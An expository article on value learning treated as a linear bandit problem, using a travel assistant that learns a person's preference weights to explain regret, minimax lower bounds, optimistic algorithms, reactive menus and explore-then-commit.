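# How much a value-learning AI must probe before acting: linear bandits and the learning of a person's preferences

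## An assistant that must learn what a person wants

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research concerned with machines that must learn what a person wants while acting on that person's behalf. The machine, here called *the assistant*, starts without a full statement of the person's preferences. It collects evidence from what the person says, rates or chooses, and acts on its best inference so far. The person, here called *the principal*, may be a user, an overseer or anyone else whose preferences the assistant serves.

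*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the usual reason for not simply writing a person's preferences down. When an objective mentions only some of the things people care about, a strong optimiser tends to drive the rest to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. A travel assistant told to minimise price books the 4 a.m. bus with three changes. If departures before five are forbidden, it books the bus at 5.01. Soares concludes that a safe learner has to notice the dimensions on which it has no data and ask its operators about them, but warns that it could ask many irrelevant questions first. The system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and reach the important question long after the programmers had lost interest.

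So the assistant must sometimes try things or ask questions mainly to learn, but it can't do so without limit. Two lines of research, which developed separately, bear on how much of this probing is unavoidable and how much a good method can eliminate.

The older one began in 1933, when William R. Thompson asked how a medical trial might shift patients towards the better drug while the evidence was still coming in. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied mice choosing between the two arms of a maze, and then people choosing between the two levers of a machine with unknown payouts. *Bandit problems* take their name from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. In these problems, a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the result of what it chose. Web companies later used the methods for adverts, prices and news. The linear version, in which options have measurable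 features, dates from 1999.

LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the newer line of work to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who proposed an agent with a probability distribution over many possible utility functions rather than one fixed function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a game in which the human's reward function scores both human and robot, but the robot does not know that function at first. Bandit theory has sharper theorems, but its reward is usually a click or a sale, which a machine can count, whereas the reward in value learning is a person's utility, which nobody can measure directly.

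### Utility as a weighted sum

Each option comes with $d$ numbers, its *features*, such as time, price and comfort. Write them as a vector $x$. The principal has *weights*, another $d$ numbers, which say how much each feature matters; write them as $\theta$. The *utility* of the option is the inner product of the two:

$$u(x) = x^\top\theta = x_1\theta_1 + x_2\theta_2 + \dots + x_d\theta_d .$$

Suppose a train is two hours faster than the usual one and costs 30 euros more. If the principal's weights are 0.3 per hour saved and −0.01 per euro, the train's utility relative to the usual one is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The assistant can look up the hours and the euros in a timetable, but it has to learn the weights.

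The linear form is useful because a person's rating of one train is evidence about every other option that shares its features, including new ones. Without some structure of this kind, the assistant would have to try each option separately, which is hopeless when the available flights change from day to day.

A linear utility assumes constant exchange rates between features, so the fifth hour of a journey counts against it as much as the first, and a window seat is worth the same on a tram as on a mountain railway. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, lists diminishing returns and interactions between features among the things a linear utility misses. A designer can partly fix this by adding features such as "hours beyond the sixth" or "window seat with a view", because the model has to be linear only in the weights, not in the raw measurements.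 But each added feature increases $d$ and gives the assistant one more weight to learn.

Applied work also uses the linear model, including recent work with language models. In *Hierarchical Exploration for Accelerating Contextual Bandits*, Yue, Hong and Guestrin (2012) represented each news reader as an unknown weight vector over article features, and tested their method in simulation and on live readers. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), a language model proposes the features in plain words, such as whether an article discusses science, and the method assumes that the user's preferences are linear in those features.

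### One round, and what it can cost

The assistant acts over $T$ rounds, the *horizon*. Each round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The assistant sees a *menu* $\mathcal{A}_t$: the options open to it in this round, with all their features. (Bandit papers call this the action set.)
2. It picks one option, $x_t$.
3. It receives feedback on that option only, say a rating $y_t = x_t^\top\theta + \eta_t$.

The last term, $\eta_t$, is noise that averages to zero. It represents influences such as the principal's mood, a crying baby in the next row, or a careless tap on the screen.

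The word "only" in the third step makes the problem hard. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts this *bandit feedback* with *full feedback*, where the learner also finds out how the alternatives would have done. An investor who buys one stock gets full feedback because she still sees the closing prices of the others, but a traveller who takes the bus can't rate the train. If the assistant books only buses, and no bus has a dining car, it will learn nothing about how much weight the traveller gives to dining cars, even from years of ratings.

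The assistant therefore has to probe. *Probing* means acting or asking in order to learn, even though the immediate result is expected to be worse. Bandit researchers call this "exploration", and they call taking whatever looks best at present "exploitation".

To say what probing costs, and what too little of it costs, one needs a common measure. *Regret* is the total utility that the assistant loses, over all rounds, compared with always taking the best option on the menu:

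$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}_t} x^\top\theta \;-\; x_t^\top\theta\Big).$$

Regret measures how much worse the assistant's choices are because it does not know $\theta$. It excludes bad luck, because the formula leaves out the noise, and it excludes the effect of a poor menu, because the ideal chooser faces the same one. Since regret depends only on the choices made, it can be low even when the assistant is still quite wrong about some of the weights.

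Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per decision, $R_T/T$, shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. If regret is linear, the assistant keeps losing a fixed amount per decision on average. Yue and colleagues found both kinds in simulations based on 77 reader profiles and 100 article features. One of their learners explored only a five-dimensional summary of the features. Averaged over all the readers, it did far better than a learner that started from scratch in the full space, but its regret was linear for the ten readers whose tastes fitted the summary worst.

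Any particular regret figure depends on the true weights, and the assistant doesn't know those. Hence *minimax regret*: the smallest regret that any method can guarantee against the worst possible weights,

$$R_T^* = \min_{\text{methods}}\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R_T].$$

Minimax regret is a pessimistic standard, since a real principal doesn't choose preferences to make the assistant fail. Yue and colleagues also consider average regret over a population of users, under which a method can benefit from what earlier users were like. But minimax regret requires no assumption about who the principal is, which is a good reason to begin with it. For linear utilities, it grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$.

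An example with three rounds illustrates all of this. Every morning the menu has the same two trains, a fast one with features (speed 1, comfort 0) and a comfortable one with features (speed 0, comfort 1). The assistant already knows that the weight on speed is 0.5. The weight on comfort is either 0.8 or 0, and the assistant considers these equally likely, so its estimate is 0.4. We assume for now that the ratings have no noise.

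The assistant currently estimates the fast train's value at 0.5 and the comfortable train's at 0.4, so taking the comfortable one in round one as a probe gives up an expected 0.1. If the comfort weight turns out to be 0.8, the assistant stays with the comfortable train and gains 0.3 over the fast one in each of the two remaining rounds, or 0.6 in total. The chance of this is one half, so the expected later gain is 0.3, three times what the probe gives up in round one.

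| Method | Regret if comfort weight is 0.8 | Regret if it is 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never probe | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Probe in round one, then take the better train | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe in round one with probability 9/14, otherwise never | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The bottom row is the minimax solution. It tosses a biased coin so that the expected loss is the same under both possible weights. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.32, the lowest any method can achieve. The plain probe averages 0.25 when the two weights are equally likely, so the minimax method is not the best on average.

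Whether a probe is worthwhile depends heavily on how many rounds remain. In the last round it is a waste, because no later decision can use the answer. Once the ratings are noisy again, with a variance of one, a single rating hardly separates a weight of 0.8 from a weight of 0. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so the two weights are four standard errors apart. Those 25 probes lose at most 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 in reward. They cannot fit into three rounds, but they are well worth making over 10,000 rounds, when never probing could lose 3,000.

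### Ten features, ten thousand decisions

In an example on a more realistic scale, a travel assistant chooses routes and bookings for one principal. Each option has $d = 10$ features: price, travel time, departure time, number of changes, longest wait, comfort, walking distance, punctuality, luggage allowance and emissions. The horizon is $T = 10{,}000$ decisions, which include small choices such as which tram to take, where to park and when to leave for the airport. At ten decisions a day, the assistant would reach that horizon in under three years.

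On a typical menu, a good option has a utility about 1 higher than a bad one. The noise in a rating has variance 1, so a single rating is typically off by about as much as that gap. Over 10,000 decisions, an assistant that loses 0.1 units of utility each time ends with a regret of 1,000, and one that always takes a bad option ends with a regret near 10,000.

Researchers have built smaller assistants of the same kind. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced FlightPref, a game in which an assistant is given three new flights each round, each with eight features, and must learn one user's preferences over successive rounds. It may guess the user's favourite or ask the user to describe the flight they want. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests language models on a more recent task, designed by Qiu and colleagues,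 with four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

Feedback can reach the assistant through several channels, and the cost of learning depends on which one is open:

- *Ratings* score the option that the assistant picked, as in the protocol above.
- *Comparisons* say which of two options the principal prefers, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of preference.
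- *The principal's own choice* shows the assistant which option on the menu the person would have taken.
- *Paid questions* are a separate act with a price in time or patience, like the multiple-choice question about a single aspect of the user's preference that the flight assistant in *Value of Information* (2026) can generate.

The case for probing varies across this list. In Qiu and colleagues' task, the assistant sees the user's favourite at the end of every round, whatever it recommended, so a deliberately odd recommendation would teach it nothing extra. When the user gives ratings instead, making an odd recommendation may be the only way to find out whether the user likes it.

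### Three assumptions that people may break

The model treats the features as known. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) lists eight for FlightPref: arrival time before a meeting, four airlines, longest stop, number of stops and price. Legroom has no weight in that model, so if a traveller cares mostly about legroom, the assistant will attribute the preference to whichever airline has the roomier seats. Asking people to name the relevant features does not guarantee a fix because, as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* notes, they may specify them wrongly. A language model that proposes the list can also leave features out.

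It also takes preferences as fixed, so one $\theta$ has to serve for all 10,000 decisions. Experiments tend to stipulate this. In one of the prompts in *Value of Information*, the simulated user says, "My preferences are fixed; infer them and choose." Actual travellers' preferences can change when they have children, change jobs, or take a night train on the assistant's suggestion and discover that they love it. In the last case, the probe changed the preference it was meant to measure.

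The regret formula also counts only the utility a probe loses in that round. In this model, the next menu always arrives and the principal never loses patience. That is close enough to the truth for a choice of tram, but it was never true of the medical trials that started the subject. Stanford uses the choice of a drug dose as an example in which a poor probe can injure the patient and the learner has few patients to learn from. Travel choices can also do serious harm. An assistant that books a tight connection to find out how much the principal minds risk may make that person miss a funeral, a loss too large for a scale on which good and bad options differ by about one.

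## The least regret any learner can guarantee

Minimax regret grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, which follows from two separate results. Every method loses at least about that much for some principal, and a known method loses only a little more, whoever the principal is.

Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) proved the first lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$ in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, for a menu shaped like a product of discs. According to *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2026), Paat Rusmevichientong and John Tsitsiklis proved a bound of the same order for a ball in 2010, and Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári did so in a more general setting in 2020. The derivation below is Lattimore and Szepesvári's and uses a cube, where the argument is easiest to follow.

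### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose the assistant can set each feature anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of the others, so that the menu is a $d$-dimensional cube. Each of the principal's weights is tiny, either $+1/\sqrt{T}$ or $-1/\sqrt{T}$, and the assistant doesn't know which. The best option sets each feature to 1 or −1, matching the sign of its weight, so the assistant has to learn $d$ signs. The ratings it learns from have noise of variance 1.

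A wrong answer is cheap in any single round. If feature $i$ has the wrong sign, it costs at least $1/\sqrt{T}$ in that round. But if the sign is wrong in half of all rounds, that one feature costs at least

$$\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}=\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}.$$

The ratings give the assistant only limited evidence about the sign of each weight. Suppose two principals agree on every weight except the $i$-th, which has a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. If both rate the same option $x_t$, their average ratings differ by $2x_{t,i}/\sqrt{T}$, which is at most $2/\sqrt{T}$. *Relative entropy* measures how well data separate two hypotheses. For normal noise of variance 1, it is half the squared difference in means, so one rating contributes at most $2/T$. These contributions add up over rounds, so the total after $T$ rounds is at most 2. The assistant can't raise this limit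 by choosing options more cleverly, because the calculation already allows it the most informative option in every round.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns that ceiling into a chance of error. For any event $E$, and for probabilities $P$ and $P'$ under the two principals,

$$P(E)+P'(\text{not }E)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-\text{relative entropy}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-2}.$$

Let $E$ be the event that the assistant gets feature $i$ wrong for the first principal in at least half the rounds. If $E$ does not happen, the assistant gets the feature wrong for the second principal in more than half of them. The probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least $e^{-2}/2$, so for at least one of the principals, the probability is at least $e^{-2}/4$, or about 3.4%.

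Now average over all $2^d$ possible principals. For each feature they fall into pairs of this kind, so the average chance of a long-lasting mistake is at least $e^{-2}/4$ per feature. At least one principal must do no better than the average. For that principal, the chances summed over the $d$ features come to at least $d\,e^{-2}/4$, and each such mistake costs at least $\sqrt{T}/2$:

$$R_T\;\ge\; d\cdot\frac{e^{-2}}{4}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\;=\;\frac{e^{-2}}{8}\,d\sqrt{T}\;\approx\;0.017\,d\sqrt{T}.$$

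The proof depends on the size of the weights, $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is also the standard error of a weight's estimate after $T$ ratings that test its feature at full strength. Such an estimate has the wrong sign about one time in six. A learner would need fewer ratings to detect larger weights, and would incur less regret from mistakes about smaller ones. Repeating the calculation with weights of $\pm c/\sqrt{T}$ gives a bound of $(c\,e^{-2c^2}/8)\,d\sqrt{T}$. This bound is largest at $c=1/2$, where the constant is 0.038, and is practically zero at $c=10$.

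For the travel assistant, with ten features and 10,000 decisions, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The cube argument therefore guarantees a regret of at least 17, or 38 with the better choice of $c$. Even 38 is only about 0.004 per decision. The principals who cause this regret have weights of 0.005 each, so for them the best and worst options on the whole menu differ by 0.1. In the running example, a good option beats a bad one by about 1, so perhaps only a nearly indifferent traveller is hard to learn.

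On a rounded menu, that hope fails. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound for menus in the shape of an ellipsoid. If the menu has $d+2$ dimensions, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best option beats the one at the menu's centre by $B$, then for some weights the regret is at least

$$\min\left(\frac{\sigma d\sqrt{T}}{16},\;\frac{BT}{4}\right).$$

They also proved that such weights exist close to any given weights. For example, if a ball-shaped menu has ten features and a traveller has $B=0.5$, the best and worst options differ by 1. This traveller's weights have length 0.5, and within a distance of 0.2 of them there is another set of weights with the same $B$ for which the regret is at least 50. Strong preferences don't help here because the best point on a round menu moves whenever the weights do, so the assistant never reaches a stage where one option is clearly best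 and further precision is useless.

*A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026) splits the loss in one round on such a menu into two parts: a precision cost, from error in the estimated best option, and an information-acquisition cost, from stepping away from that option. A rough calculation with weights of length about 1 shows how the two combine. If the assistant steps aside by a distance $a$, it loses something of order $a^2$. After $t$ rounds of this, it has gathered information of order $ta^2/d$ in each of about $d$ sideways directions, so its squared error, summed over those directions, is of order $d^2/(ta^2)$. The loss per round is then of order

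$$a^2+\frac{d^2}{t\,a^2},$$

and the best compromise is $a^2=d/\sqrt{t}$. Both parts then equal $d/\sqrt{t}$, and adding them over $T$ rounds gives $d\sqrt{T}$ again. On a round menu, then, about half of the unavoidable loss pays for probing, and the other half comes from what the assistant still doesn't know.

Researchers have only partly settled how far this extends to other menus. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits*, proved an optimal lower bound for a wide class of convex menus, but they describe finding a formula for the minimax regret of any given menu as an open problem.

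### A method that comes close

The standard method for the upper bound is *optimism*, in which the learner picks the option whose value could be highest given the evidence so far. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gave the version that most later work uses.

The assistant begins by estimating the weights from its past ratings with *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a mild pull towards zero:

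$$\hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s y_s,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s x_s^\top .$$

The sum inside $V_t$ is the *design matrix*. It measures how much the assistant has learned in each direction and grows in a direction only when the assistant takes options that point that way. The small term $\lambda I$ makes the formula usable before the assistant has tried every direction.

Next, the assistant needs to know how wrong this estimate could be. Write $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$ for length measured with a matrix $M$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights satisfy the following inequality in every round:

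$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta\|_{V_t}\;\le\;\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+S\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

Here $R$ is the scale of the noise and $S$ is a known upper limit on the length of $\theta$. The weights that satisfy the inequality form a *confidence ellipsoid* around the estimate, which is narrower in directions that the assistant has tested more.

The usual formulas for error margins in regression assume that somebody fixed the experiments beforehand. But the assistant's choices depend on earlier ratings and the noise in them. If a careless tap makes buses look bad, the assistant stops choosing them and never gets the ratings that would correct the mistake. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) handles this dependence with a theory of sums divided by their own accumulated variability, a subject that goes back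 to Student, who devised the t-test.

With the ellipsoid in hand, the assistant computes the highest plausible utility of each option and takes the option with the largest value:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}_{t+1}}\Big(x^\top\hat\theta_t+\rho_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big).$$

The first term is the estimated utility, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for options that point in directions the assistant has rarely tried. In the two-train example, suppose the assistant knows that the fast train is worth 0.5 and estimates the comfortable one at 0.4, with a margin of 0.3. The comfortable train could be worth 0.7, so the assistant chooses it. If the estimate stays at 0.4 while the ratings shrink the margin below 0.1, the assistant goes back to the fast train. The assistant needs no separate schedule of probes, because the bonus falls as it learns.

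The regret bound rests on one observation. Suppose the ellipsoid contains the true weights. Then the best option's true utility is at most its highest plausible utility, which in turn is at most that of the chosen option. So the assistant's loss can't exceed the amount by which it overrated what it chose, and the ellipsoid limits that amount:

$$\text{loss in round } t\;\le\;2\rho_{t-1}\,\|x_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}} .$$

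A large loss is therefore possible only when the assistant takes an option about which it was very uncertain, and in that case the rating teaches it a lot. Such rounds must become rare. To see how rare, note what one new option does to the determinant of $V$:

$$\det V_t=\det V_{t-1}\,\big(1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\big).$$

Every uncertain choice multiplies the determinant, but it can't grow very fast. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, then $\ln(\det V_T/\det V_0)$ is at most $d\ln(1+TL^2/(d\lambda))$. Since $\min(1,u)\le 2\ln(1+u)$, the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most twice that. This step is the *elliptical potential lemma*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then converts a bound on the sum of squares into a bound on the sum itself. Provided that no single round loses more than 2 and $\rho_T$ is at least 1,

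$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{8\,T\,\rho_T^2\;d\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)} .$$

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, point out that the dimension $d$ enters through both the radius $\rho_T$ and the summed uncertainty, each of which contributes a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Together they give $d\sqrt{T}$ times a logarithm of $T$, which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm. The 2008 version by Dani and colleagues had a larger logarithmic factor, $(\log T)^{3/2}$.

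With actual numbers, the guarantee is disappointing. Suppose no feature vector or weight vector is longer than 1, and take $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=1/T$. For ten features and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 24,000, more than twice what the assistant would lose by taking a bad option every time. The guarantee falls below one unit of utility per decision only after about 100,000 decisions, which would take more than 27 years at ten decisions a day. The bound is this large partly because each inequality in the proof loosens it, and the algorithm doesn't necessarily perform that badly.

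The leading term, $d\sqrt{T}=1{,}000$, corresponds to an average loss of 0.1 per decision, which is a reasonable guess at the scale, though neither bound proves it. The rate is more useful for comparisons. The average loss is proportional to $d/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. If a designer adds features to make a linear utility more realistic, the number of decisions needed to reach the same average loss grows with the square of the number of features. An assistant with twenty features needs 40,000 decisions to reach the average that one with ten features reaches in 10,000.

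*Thompson sampling*, an alternative to optimism that descends from the 1933 work on medical trials, draws one plausible set of weights at random and acts as if it were true. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proven bound for one linear version has $d^{3/2}$ in place of $d$. They also note that on a continuous menu such as a ball, optimism is hard to use because nobody knows a fast way to find the option with the highest plausible utility. Their method avoids this search by estimating the length of $\theta$, exploring for a while and then committing, and it matches their lower bound without any logarithm. The difficulty doesn't arise for a list of twenty trains, because the assistant can compute the formula for each one.

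### Short menus, and menus that react

A list of twenty trains is also very different from a cube. With only $K$ options in each round, the assistant needs accurate predictions for those options, not accurate weights in every direction. The confidence ellipsoid has a radius of order $\sqrt{d}$ because it must cover all directions at once. For $K$ options named beforehand, a margin of order $\sqrt{\log K}$ would be enough, and the regret would drop from $d\sqrt{T}$ to about $\sqrt{dT\log K}$.

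The problem is again that earlier ratings influence which data the assistant collects. A more elaborate algorithm, SupLinUCB, avoids this by sorting past rounds into layers and estimating the weights separately in each. It assigns rounds so that the noise within a layer stays independent of the assignment. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved that its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors and that no method can do better than $\sqrt{dT}$. Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, nearly closed the remaining gap, giving a rate of $\sqrt{dT\log T\log K}$ for menus of $K \le 2^{d/2}$ options. They showed that the $\log T$ factor is unavoidable by constructing sequences of changing menus for which the elliptical potential lemma is tight.

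All of these results on short menus assume that the menus are fixed before the first round, which is often false for a travel assistant. If it books a hotel by the harbour on Monday, Tuesday's menu consists of trams from the harbour. A booking site may tailor its offers to earlier purchases. A traveller who gave last week's coach a low rating may strike coaches off the list, even though that rating was partly noise. In each case the menu depends on the same ratings the assistant learned from, which breaks the independence that SupLinUCB relies on. The optimistic algorithm still works because its confidence ellipsoid covers every direction, and therefore any menu, but its regret guarantee is the larger $d\sqrt{T}$.

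It was unclear how much of that increase was necessary until *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) settled the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for horizons of at least $d^2$. The table compares the results. Its last column evaluates each rate at $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, omitting constants and factors of $\log T$.

| Menu | Rate of minimax regret | Leading term in the example |
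|---|---|---|
| Rich fixed set, such as a cube or ball | $d\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| $K$ options, all menus fixed in advance (Li and colleagues) | $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ | 480 for $K=10$ |
| $K\le d$ options, menus react to the past (Jin) | $K^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$ | 560 for $K=10$ |
| $K\ge d$ options, menus react to the past (Jin) | $(d\log K)^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$, up to a ceiling of $d\sqrt{T}$ | 910 for $K=1{,}000$ |

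These figures are too close together to rank the rows. For example, the second row omits a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, which would raise its figure from 480 to nearly 1,460. The rates differ clearly only when there are many features. With $K=d$, reactive menus raise the minimax regret by a factor of about $d^{1/4}$, which is 1.8 for ten features and 10 for ten thousand.

Jin's lower bound shows how an opponent who chooses the menu can exploit a learner's ignorance. The opponent knows the true weights and can see where the assistant's estimate is wrong. They fill the menu with random options and tilt one slightly towards the error, so that it is better than the assistant believes. The assistant can't tell from the menu which option was tilted. If that option is better by $\Delta$, one rating gives only on the order of $\Delta^2/K$ information about which one it is, so the assistant keeps missing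 it for about $K/\Delta^2$ rounds. By then the ratings have revealed the error, and the opponent switches to a direction in which the estimate is still poor.

The opponent can't do this forever, because each new menu reveals a little about the weights, and a stronger tilt reveals more. The best tilt makes $\Delta$ of order $K^{1/4}\sqrt{d/T}$, and losing that amount in a constant fraction of the $T$ rounds gives regret of order $K^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$. With ten features, ten options and 10,000 decisions, and ignoring constants, the opponent would use about three such menus, each for about 3,000 rounds.

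Unlike such an opponent, a booking site doesn't know the traveller's weights and has no interest in hiding the best train, so the lower bound is pessimistic for an assistant. The bound also describes how regret grows more than what happens with menus of ordinary size. The proof uses the hidden-option construction only when $K$ is at least $2^{45}$, about 35 trillion, and below that it falls back on the older bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Thresholds like this are often chosen to make a proof easier, but the theorem still isn't evidence that ten reactive options are measurably worse than ten fixed ones.

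The matching algorithm isn't practical either, because it keeps a score for every possible history of corrections to its estimate, and the running example has about $10^{46}$ such histories. Whether a fast algorithm can reach the same rate is an open problem. Until somebody finds one, the optimistic algorithm is the sensible choice when menus react, even though its guarantee is weaker.

Reactive menus create another problem that no change of algorithm removes. Regret does not count the effect of a poor menu, even when the assistant's own choices produced it. If the assistant books a hotel an hour from the station, every journey on the next day's menu will be slow, but this adds nothing to regret. An assistant can therefore have low regret while leading its principal into a series of poor menus. Regret is safest to use as a measure where choices have little influence on later menus, as with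 trams on a commute.

### Principals who are easier than the worst case

Suppose that on every menu the best option beats each of the others by at least $\Delta$. The assistant can tell two such options apart after roughly $\log T/\Delta^2$ ratings, and each mistaken choice along the way costs about $\Delta$, so the total is around $\log T/\Delta$. For the optimistic algorithm in the linear setting, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* gives a bound of order

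$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta}\,\big(\log T+d\log\log T\big)^2 .$$

With ten features, going from 10,000 decisions to a million multiplies $d\sqrt{T}$ by 10 but multiplies this expression by only 1.6.

The logarithmic rate doesn't contradict the lower bound. If the menu consists of the corners of the cube, the hard principals from the first proof have a gap of $2/\sqrt{T}$ between the best option and the next, and dividing by that gap puts a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ back into the bound. The logarithmic rate holds for a principal whose gap stays fixed as the horizon grows. A traveller choosing between a direct train and one with three changes may have such a gap, but the gap between two trains that leave four minutes apart is tiny. On a continuous menu, some options come arbitrarily close to the best, so bounds with the smallest gap in the denominator become vacuous, as *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL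 for Linear Bandits* (2026) notes.

Optimism also has a weakness when the gaps between options are clear. Suppose a traveller who cares only about speed has three trains to choose from, with features (speed, comfort): a fast one at (1, 0), a near-twin at (0.99, 0.02), and a slow, comfortable one at (0, 1). The assistant knows that the weight on speed is 1, but not the weight on comfort. The near-twin would be the best of the first two if the weight on comfort were above 0.5, so the assistant has to rule that out.

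One ride on the slow train tests comfort at full strength and loses 1 unit of utility. A ride on the near-twin loses only 0.01, but it tests comfort at one-fiftieth of the strength, so getting the same information takes 2,500 rides and loses 25 units. The optimistic algorithm nevertheless drops the slow train once it has ruled out, with high confidence, a weight on comfort of 1 or more, because the slow train then can't be the best option. It keeps testing comfort with the near-twin while weights between 0.5 and 1 remain plausible.

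Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) proved in *The End of Optimism?* that this failing is general. They found the best possible instance-dependent rate for linear bandits with finitely many options, and showed that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling attains it. To keep total regret as low as possible, a value-learning assistant must sometimes probe an option it already knows is bad for the principal. An optimistic algorithm never takes such an option, and a principal who doesn't know the reason for the probe may well object to it.

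Knowledge from an earlier period can also lower the regret. Lazzaretto and colleagues studied a learner with a record of past decisions in which part of the weight vector stayed constant. With enough history, the leading term in the regret depends only on the remaining dimensions. If seven of the ten dimensions in the running example were constant, that term would fall from 1,000 to 300. But their method needs a record that covers every direction well, which an assistant that has always made safe choices won't have.

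The amount and form of the noise also affect regret. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Parameter Noise* (2026) studies noise in the weights, which vary randomly from round to round around a fixed average, as they might for a traveller who minds crowds more on some days than on others. The main term of its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(K/\delta)\,M}$, where $M$ is at most the largest variance of any option's rating. Reducing $M$ to a quarter of its value halves this term.

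Regret can fall much further if the noise disappears near the best option. Lumbreras and Tomamichel (2024), in *Linear bandits with polylogarithmic minimax regret*, considered options and weights on a unit sphere, with a noise variance of at most $1-(x^\top\theta)^2$. Their algorithm's regret is of order $d^4\log^3 T$, with no $\sqrt{T}$ factor. The usual lower bound doesn't apply because it relies on two similar principals whose ratings overlap so much that the assistant confuses them. When the noise vanishes, the assistant can detect even a small difference between them. Lumbreras and Tomamichel compare their method to tuning an analogue radio, where small turns of the knob are enough once the signal comes in.

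For ten features, the factor $d^4$ keeps the formula above $d\sqrt{T}$ at any realistic horizon. Ignoring constants, the formula gives the lower value only after about two quadrillion decisions. In the paper's low-dimensional simulation, the advantage appeared much earlier. At 10,000 rounds, the fitted curves give a regret of about 160 for the paper's algorithm and 270 for the standard optimistic one.

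Their original motive was measuring quantum states, where physics guarantees that the noise behaves this way. They suggest that recommendations may be similar, because a user's response becomes more certain as the suggestion approaches what the user wants. That seems plausible for a choice between two songs, but it is doubtful for ratings of a journey, since a crying baby can shift the rating of a perfect train as much as that of a bad one.

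## How long to probe before acting

In *explore-then-commit*, the simplest way to organise learning, the assistant probes for a fixed number of rounds and then always takes the option that looks best. With ten features and 10,000 decisions, and if all the model's assumptions hold, the best number of probes is about 707 on a round menu and about 630 on a fixed list of options. At ten decisions a day, the probing would take nine or ten weeks. Each probe uses up a real decision, unlike a question that is asked separately and carries its own penalty.

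### A round menu

Suppose the menu is a ball of radius one, the principal's weights have length one, and the noise in a rating has variance one. The best option points in the same direction as the weights and is worth 1, while the opposite option is worth −1.

The assistant makes $m$ probes, cycling through the features. Each probe sets one feature to full strength, positive as often as negative, and leaves the others at zero. Such options are worth 0 on average, so a probe loses about 1. Each feature is probed $m/d$ times, so the estimate of its weight has variance $d/m$. The squared errors of all $d$ weights add up to about $d^2/m$.

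The assistant then commits to the option that points along its estimate. If the estimate is off by a small angle $\delta$, that option is worth $\cos\delta$ and loses $1-\cos\delta\approx\delta^2/2$ in every later round. Because the weights have length one, $\delta^2$ is roughly the squared error, so the later loss is about $d^2/(2m)$ per round. Adding the two parts gives

$$R_T\;\approx\; m+\frac{T\,d^2}{2m},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad m=d\sqrt{T/2},\quad\text{where}\quad R_T\approx d\sqrt{2T}.$$

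In the running example, this means 707 probes and a total regret of about 1,414, half from the probes and half from later mistakes. When the probing stops, the assistant's estimates of the weights are still crude. Each has a standard error of 0.12, while a typical weight is about 0.32 in size. The remaining errors add 0.07 of regret per decision, but removing them would take more probing than the improvement is worth.

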